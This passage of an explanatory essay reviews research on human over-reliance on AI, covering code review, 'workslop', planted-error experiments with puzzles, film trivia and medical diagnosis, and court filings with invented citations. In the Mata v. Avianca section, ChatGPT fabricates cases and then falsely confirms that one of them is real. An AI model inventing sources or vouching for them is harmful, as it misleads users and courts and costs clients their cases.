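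The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The study by He and colleagues counted pull requests, which Chen and Stratton treat as a step toward finished software. The company whose pull requests doubled may have finished far fewer than twice as many features. It may have avoided a worse bottleneck by moving so much review to AI, though neither study tested that.

### What a flat revert rate can mean

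If human review had been catching serious faults, one would expect more problems once people did less of it. A common sign of a problem is a revert, which undoes an earlier change, often because that change broke something. At this company, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts but submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same collection of code.

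Much of the human checking may have been redundant. Half of all pull requests already received only a silent approval, which changes nothing in the code. AI reviewers may also catch many of the faults that people used to catch. If the company steered its safest changes away from human reviewers, it could have saved their time at little risk.

But the share of silent approvals held steady, while the share of reviews with written comments fell by almost half. The decline was therefore in the reviews most likely to have improved the code. Programmers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, and losing that benefit would not lead to reverts within a few weeks.

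The harm may also be real but not yet visible. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people were now reading the code. Most of the AI-written changes were also recent. Their share rose fastest after November 2025, and the records end the following April, which leaves little time for a rare fault or a confusing design to cause trouble. Rapid growth also lowers the measured revert rate. If the number of pull requests grows by 10% a month and people undo bad ones a month later, the company divides reverts of last month's pull requests by this month's larger total, and the rate looks about 9% lower than it is.

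The increase in bug fixes is the most worrying figure. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds, so the share that were bug fixes was about 1.4 times as large. AI makes repairs easy, so developers may have repaired faulty code instead of undoing it. They may equally have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, and He and colleagues had no records that would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also sorted the pull requests mainly by their titles and similar labels, and AI tools write titles more uniformly than people do, which could have inflated the count.

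Other research supports both readings. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up for a while but ended up with more complex code. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers built on code that others had written with AI help, and that code was no harder to maintain.

The flat revert rate is good evidence against a large increase in code so bad that people quickly removed it. But it only weakly supports the claim that human review was redundant, because bug fixes rose and little time had passed. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes that only AI had approved and count the serious faults.

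### Passing the checking to someone else

Programmers can run their code and undo a bad change, but someone who receives a weak report from a colleague has to read it, work out what is wrong and decide whether to fix it or send it back. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they argue that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

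Their evidence is an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, which the coaching company BetterUp ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. About 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with, according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With 'Workslop'*. They estimated that 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop, as The Decoder reported in *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most of it came from peers or from people who worked for them. About half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability afterwards, Fortune (2025) reported.

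The estimates of hours are the weakest part of this evidence. METR's developers recorded their time on every task and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They were better at judging how long a task would take, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). So a worker may remember roughly how long she spent on a bad report. But to estimate how much extra time it took, she also has to guess how long a good one would have taken, and the developers got that kind of comparison wrong.

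Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced what they received. They may have counted a colleague's dull memo as workslop because dull memos now look like AI. Offices had plenty of bad memos before 2023, and without a figure for those, nobody can tell how much of the wasted time is new. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since it presents its coaching platform as part of the remedy. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people receive work they believe a colleague did not check, but its estimate of nearly two hours per instance deserves little weight, as does any cost calculated from it.

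*AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, compares unchecked AI output to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. In this analogy, someone who passes on AI output without checking it takes out a loan. The principal is the checking and correction still to be done, and interest builds up while the errors remain. Unlike with an ordinary loan, someone else often has to repay it, perhaps a manager, teacher, client or judge.

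Suppose a worker skips a 25-minute check on a report and sends it to five colleagues, who each lose ten minutes to an error in it. She saves 25 minutes, but her colleagues lose 50 in total. Her own productivity figures still improve, as would those of any company that measured only writing speed. *AI Debt* therefore proposes judging AI by its effect on the whole chain of work. Its remedies include rules about what must be checked before work counts as done, automated tests of citations, and rights for the people who receive the work. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not measure how large the debt is.

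## Experiments that plant wrong answers: reasoning puzzles and medical questions

When someone passes on a chatbot's mistake, it is hard to tell whether they trusted the chatbot too much or would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by planting the mistakes themselves. They decide which of the assistant's answers will be wrong and mix these at random with right ones. The share of wrong answers that people accept measures over-reliance, and the share of right answers that they reject measures under-reliance. Other people do the same task without the assistant, and comparing the two groups shows how much the right answers helped and how much the wrong ones hurt.

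Colombatto and colleagues gave participants only faulty advice, and Yazan and colleagues had nobody answer without the chatbot, so neither experiment used the full design.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to think the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many people have seen this puzzle before, so Shaw and Nave took their seven puzzles from a version with new wording.

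The three experiments involved 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers. Participants with AI access had a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same page as the puzzle, and could question it at length or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident rationale.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people, who had the chatbot, solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Both averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When people opened it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments,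 they followed wrong advice 73.2% of the time.

The chatbot also raised people's confidence, from an average of 65 out of 100 among those working alone to 77 among those who had it. Accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%, because the chatbot was wrong half the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore widened from about 20 points to 26. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

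The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave had expected haste to push people towards the chatbot, but people in a hurry opened it about as often as the others (on 50% of puzzles, against 54%) and followed wrong advice about as often (72% of the time, against 75%). Haste mostly made them worse at the puzzles, and without the chatbot they solved 33% instead of 47%. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, right advice made up for much of that loss. They solved 71% of the puzzles where right advice was available and 12% of those where the advice was wrong. People in a hurry showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong, since they followed right advice 67% of the time and wrong advice 72% of the time.

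In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. They still followed wrong advice more often than not. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, it's unclear which of the two helped.

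In the first experiment, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average participant's odds of following wrong advice. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the average participant's odds.

### Surrender or reasonable deference

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge, as with a calculator. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision as their own without realizing they have handed it over.

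The experiments recorded what people answered and how confident they were, but not how much they thought or whether they noticed deferring. Shaw and Nave classify a response as surrender whenever someone opened the chat, got wrong advice and gave the wrong answer it suggested. Someone who works on the bat-and-ball problem for a minute, arrives at 10 cents and then asks the chatbot, which confirms it, would count as surrendering. Such cases may well be common, because the planted answer is the one people tend to think of on their own.

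A rough calculation suggests how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. It assumes that the chatbot affected only the puzzles for which people opened it, which is plausible because people who rarely or never used it in the later experiments scored much like people without it. The 14-point drop then comes entirely from the 53% of wrong-advice puzzles on which people opened the chat, where the drop was about 27 points. So out of 100 times that someone asked and got wrong advice, about 80 ended in the wrong answer, but the advice caused only about 27 of those errors. In most of the other errors, the person would probably have been wrong without any help. The loss is still serious, but it is a third of what the acceptance rate suggests.

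Following the advice may also have been sensible. Shaw and Nave grant that people can do best by deferring to a system that is statistically better than they are, and their results illustrate this. The table compares the share of puzzles people solved alone with the share they solved when they had the chatbot, counting right and wrong advice together.

| Experiment and condition | Alone | With the chatbot |
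|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% |

People did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time in four of the five conditions, because on their own they were wrong more than half the time. The advantage disappeared only in the condition where payment and feedback had raised their unaided score to 64%. In the second and third experiments, each person solved only one puzzle alone, so small differences there are uncertain. Participants also had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the chatbot. If they expected it to be right nine times out of ten, they had an even better reason to follow it.

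The ease of checking the answers counts against the participants. Adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes a few seconds, so following a usually reliable adviser without doing the sum saves very little effort. In the third experiment, people were also about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. The feedback in that experiment is weaker evidence that they were unreasonable, because it gave them little to learn from. A typical participant had the chatbot for six puzzles, of which about three came with wrong advice, and opened the chat for perhaps half of those, so they would have had only one or two bad experiences.

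Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without adding a financial incentive. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how persuasive the model still was.

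When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model persuaded them 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

That is roughly how a reasonable person would treat an adviser she expects to be good. But the participants who got no feedback failed to notice over four conversations that the model's arguments were bad. This was partly because the questions were hard. In a trial run, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so participants had little knowledge to test the arguments against. The word "surrender" doesn't quite fit, because it suggests that people stop thinking. These participants had already committed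 themselves to an answer and spent minutes debating it, and a model that had always been wrong still persuaded almost half of them.

It is well established that people accept wrong advice, but the idea that they have given up their own reasoning is one interpretation of this. Shaw and Nave found the same basic pattern in all three of their experiments and in a small online sample. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with different questions but did not rerun the original puzzles.

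### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also argue that deferring to AI may be reasonable, because if its advice is usually good, a decline in independent judgement may just be an efficient division of labour. They add that Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer.

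In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Such details rarely appear in text online, and the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

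In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, participants who asked for advice saw a wrong answer the researchers had saved earlier, and people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. The other three experiments gave similar results. When nothing depended on being right, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

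In the last three experiments, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice less often and answered more questions correctly. When the researchers reminded them of the payments before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI available and from 32% to 41% without it. The rates were similar in the final experiment, where the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. People declined 1% of the questions without payments and 7% with them.

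Whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on how reliable the adviser seems beforehand. The participants had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong, and a question about a film must have looked like something a chatbot would know. Marcoccia and colleagues are therefore mistaken to argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation because it was wrong. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of real harm. On at least 18 questions in every 100, people answered wrongly when they would have been right without AI, so they had some knowledge of their own and didn't use it.

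The experiments also don't show that AI changes how sure people need to be before they answer, a possibility Marcoccia and colleagues raise. With the payments they used, answering makes sense for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Participants who had AI and stood to win or lose money were 74% sure on average, so most of them were right to answer given their confidence, but that confidence was too high. Even if their standard stayed the same, people would stop saying "I don't know" once a plausible answer had made them confident enough.

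A plausible answer from a friend or a search engine might have the same effect, but no group in these experiments received one. Jones and colleagues did compare advisers, and found that people went along with a language model 83% of the time and with another person 65% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

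### Whether expertise protects people

A doctor reading a case history can check advice against years of training, while people answering film trivia or riddles often have little knowledge to check it against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

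Reviewers graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which doctors had received the errors. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and those with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for doctors with error-free recommendations and 76.1% for those with planted errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores appear to average all six cases. If so, and if the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those cases averaged about 28 points.

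This 14-point difference and the 14-point drop on the puzzles measure different things. Shaw and Nave measured a drop below what people achieved alone. Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so they compared bad advice with good advice. The same comparison on the puzzles gave a gap of 40 points. The doctors did worse with bad advice than with good, but the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better with none. It also doesn't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

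*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, summarises a simulated diagnostic study that includes the missing baseline. The 223 health professionals in the study were significantly less accurate with wrong AI support than with no support. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a clearer test of the effect of experience. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

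| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that experience no longer mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though the very experienced group's accuracy still fell by 37 points. The suggestions were simulated ratings without any generated text, so the study did not test whether fluent explanations make the problem worse. The run of ten right suggestions gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system, which makes their deference more understandable.

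Experts therefore seem to be partly protected. The protection probably comes from knowledge of the subject, since it grew with experience in reading mammograms but not with experience of AI.

A second trial tested a way to help doctors notice doubtful recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families.

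Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They may have examined the doubtful cases more carefully, as the researchers hoped. But the ratings also gave them a second opinion from three other models, so a doctor could have improved her score just by distrusting anything rated red. The benefit in a clinic would depend on whether the other models catch a chatbot's own errors. These may be harder to catch than errors that researchers insert, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

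### When people do worse than the model alone

Planted errors reveal over-reliance, but people also fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 American doctors a language model and left the others with conventional resources. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone on the same cases scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model therefore missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

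Members of the public had even more trouble. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten. They asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any sources they liked.

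When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. People with a model did no better than the control group on either question.

Bean and colleagues did not plant any errors, and over-reliance explains little of this result. Participants would have scored far higher if they had accepted everything that a model with the full facts would have told them. Part of the problem was the information participants provided. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, although the models also produced some misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it.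 Checking the reply more carefully would not help her much, because it may be a reasonable answer to the wrong description.

These models are now well behind the best available, and a newer one might ask about the stiff neck. The result is still a reason not to judge a medical chatbot by its exam scores, because its users have to supply the facts that an exam question already includes.

People have some ability to judge an AI system's reply. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed 338 people health information from an AI system next to the source text, and randomly varied whether the information was correct. Participants trusted correct information more than incorrect information. The difference was smaller among people who said they depended more on generative AI, and highlighting important passages did not significantly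 change it.

Ahmed and colleagues call this "learned dependency", but they did not observe how the dependency developed. They randomized the accuracy of the information and only measured dependency, using a questionnaire. Heavy use of AI may have weakened people's ability to tell right from wrong information, or people who were already poor at judging health information may have come to depend on AI. The study also measured trust rather than reliance, so a participant who trusted the incorrect text might still have hesitated to act on it.

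### Making people think before they see the answer

If people accept wrong answers because they stop thinking too soon, an interface could make them think first. Designers call such features cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where doctors use deliberate interruptions to guard against hasty diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who had to swap an ingredient in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates. One asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them revise their choice. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

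People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation simply appeared on the screen. But they disliked the extra steps, and gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective designs.

Later chatbot experiments suggest that some of these measures are weak on their own. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chat themselves, and still followed most of the wrong advice. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who had to ask for advice answered only slightly more questions correctly than people who saw it automatically (11% against 7% without payments, and 16% against 14% with them). Clicking a button takes almost no effort and doesn't require thinking about the question.

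Answering before consulting the AI takes more effort, but it did not reliably protect people either. Jones and colleagues had everyone answer the questions and rate their confidence before the conversations began, yet without feedback, many people still changed their minds after talking with a consistently wrong model. Someone who has already answered can notice that the AI disagrees with her, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is right.

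Answering first also takes as long as working alone, so the AI no longer saves time. A puzzle takes only half a minute, and a doctor may think a few minutes worthwhile for a diagnosis she would want to reach herself anyway. But the analyst who has to produce a pension briefing would have to write it first. Forcing people to decide first therefore suits short judgements with serious consequences much better than long documents. Before reading a long document, a reader could at most be asked to note the main points and figures she expects to find.

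The extra steps also gave the least help to the people who most needed them. Buçinca and colleagues found that their designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People high in this trait were already less affected by wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's study, and they were the best at resisting persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

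## Court filings with invented citations

Most participants in these experiments had a few cents at stake, or nothing. A lawyer who files a brief without checking it can lose the client's case, pay a fine and face suspension. Even so, hundreds of lawyers have cited cases that a chatbot made up or misreported.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Judge P. Kevin Castel, 2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a metal serving cart that he said had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit for such claims under an international treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

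Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law "in support", for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether any court had rejected the argument.

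Schwartz confirmed two of the cases on Fastcase. He also looked for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, though it is unclear from his testimony whether he did so before the first filing or a later one. He told the court that he had assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to get, and that he "just never thought it could be made up."

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but opened none of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and the few they had found did not support Mata's points. The court then ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, and he submitted excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese*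 excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt begins with a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

Schwartz's final account was that he first asked ChatGPT in May, after the court had threatened sanctions, whether *Varghese* was a real case. The reply was that it was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. An earlier affidavit had suggested that he asked before filing, and Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

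Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case could never have verified it. ChatGPT generated its second answer in the same way as its first, by producing plausible text, and it is plausible that a case with a full citation exists. The appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* could check, and its clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. His finding of bad faith rested largely on what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning, and he wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake then.

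### The record since 2023

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States and the rest were from dozens of other countries. Among the American cases, 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems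 with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

Three decisions from 2026 show the range of sanctions:

- In February, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.
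- In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months.
- In December, in *State v. Smith*, Nebraska's Supreme Court removed two fictitious citations and the related arguments from a criminal appeal and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

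None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Self-represented people account for about 60% of the American cases, but they may also file more AI-written documents, so the figure does not show that they check less than lawyers do. The database also leaves out every invented citation that no judge noticed or mentioned. It is fuller for the United States because court information is easier to obtain there.

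Some entries may not involve AI. Charlotin includes a few decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident, although the lawyer denied having used AI to write the passage and the court did not determine where the citations came from.

Even the trend is uncertain. Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But the database grew by 150 cases between the October and November counts, and only 117 of all its cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for the latest quarters will probably keep growing.

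In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured the error rate of models, though not of filings, in a controlled test. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Even at the lowest rate, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation if errors occur independently.

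### Three checks on a citation

A citation can be wrong in three ways, and each takes a different amount of work to rule out. The times below are rough guesses for a lawyer with online access to the opinions.

| What to check | How | Time per citation | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the citation and compare the name | About a minute | *Varghese*, in *Mata* |
| The quotation is accurate | Open the opinion and search for the words | A few minutes | 16 quotations in *Fletcher* |
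| The case supports the point | Read the opinion and compare it with the argument | 20 minutes or much longer | A case in *Fletcher* cited as reversing sanctions that it had affirmed |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes two free ways to do the first check, a public lookup page and a tool for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. The case name has to match as well as the citation number, because an invented case can carry a real case's citation, as *Varghese* did.

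The third check requires legal judgement. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation can still fail to justify a claim because the source is the wrong kind or has the wrong jurisdiction or date. A later court may also have overturned the cited decision.

Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) finds that someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database. Castel found the same problem in the earlier *Mata* filing, where only one of the real cases fully supported the arguments and one other partly did, so the brief would still have been bad if Schwartz had removed only the fake cases.

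Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, whose filing contained false quotations. He deleted the quotation marks as a correction, but the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5 look for them. It found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented cases and 53% of the wrong page references. Judging from its overall scores, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so a person would have had to sort through many false alarms. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

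### Whether cost explains the missing checks

A check is worth making if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Looking up 20 citations takes about 20 minutes, or $100 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 in the American lawyers' cases for which it had a dollar figure. The lookup is therefore worth making if it lowers the risk of such a penalty by more than about three percentage points, even before counting a suspension or a lost case. Reading all 20 opinions for 20 minutes each would cost about $2,000. Cost can therefore explain why lawyers misdescribe real cases, but it doesn't explain well why they cite cases that don't exist.

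It fits *Mata* especially badly, because Schwartz made the easy check and disregarded the result. He said he did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases, which is believable for a first-time user in early 2023. Finding two real cases may also have reassured him about the others. Castel accepted his account only in part, calling it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still believed the cases were real by May, after Avianca's lawyers, the court and Schwartz himself had all failed to find some of them.

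By then, the main drawback of checking the cases was what Schwartz might find. ChatGPT was the only source of his substantive arguments, so confirming that the cases were fake would have left him with no argument and an embarrassing admission to make. Castel concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided finding out.

LoDuca left the work to Schwartz because he trusted him as a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court. LoDuca should have checked the filing himself before signing it, but he only proofread it.

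Lawyers in several later cases blamed a lack of time, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. Time pressure was not decisive in *Mata*, where the court had granted an extra month and the lawyers filed two days early.

Ignorance of the risk is also a weaker explanation than it used to be. Elrod writes that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance, although people without lawyers often still don't know that AI can invent cases, and many cannot afford the commercial databases. Knowing the risk is not enough to prevent the mistake, because a lawyer can still feel sure of a particular citation. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who filed invented citations again after promising not to, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

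Most of these explanations come from people facing punishment, who have good reason to blame ignorance or haste rather than admit indifference. Lawyers who routinely check their citations do not appear in these records, so the cases cannot show which cause is most common.

### Who has to answer for an unchecked statement

American courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The duty continues for as long as the signer keeps making the argument, and the signer's law firm normally shares the liability. Signers are responsible whatever tool they used, so the Nebraska court could act without deciding whether AI had written the passage.

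Courts disagree about whether to make separate rules for AI. The court in *Fletcher* had earlier considered making filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text, but decided that the existing rules were enough. Other American judges have issued more than 100 orders, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to mandatory disclosure, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). In *Lnu*, the court imposed a two-year certification requirement on the lawyers' firm. Texas has proposed making everyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings, and California's bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify cited authorities, as Demir notes.

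Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to examine closely, but it doesn't verify the citations. A certification at least makes the duty to check them explicit. Still, LoDuca had already sworn that his filing was true without reading the cases, so another signature might not have changed much. When signers don't check, the work falls to opponents, clerks and judges, who are among the people *AI Debt* describes as bearing the burden. In *Fletcher*, the judges searched several legal websites for the summaries that the lawyer blamed for her errors and found none that matched.

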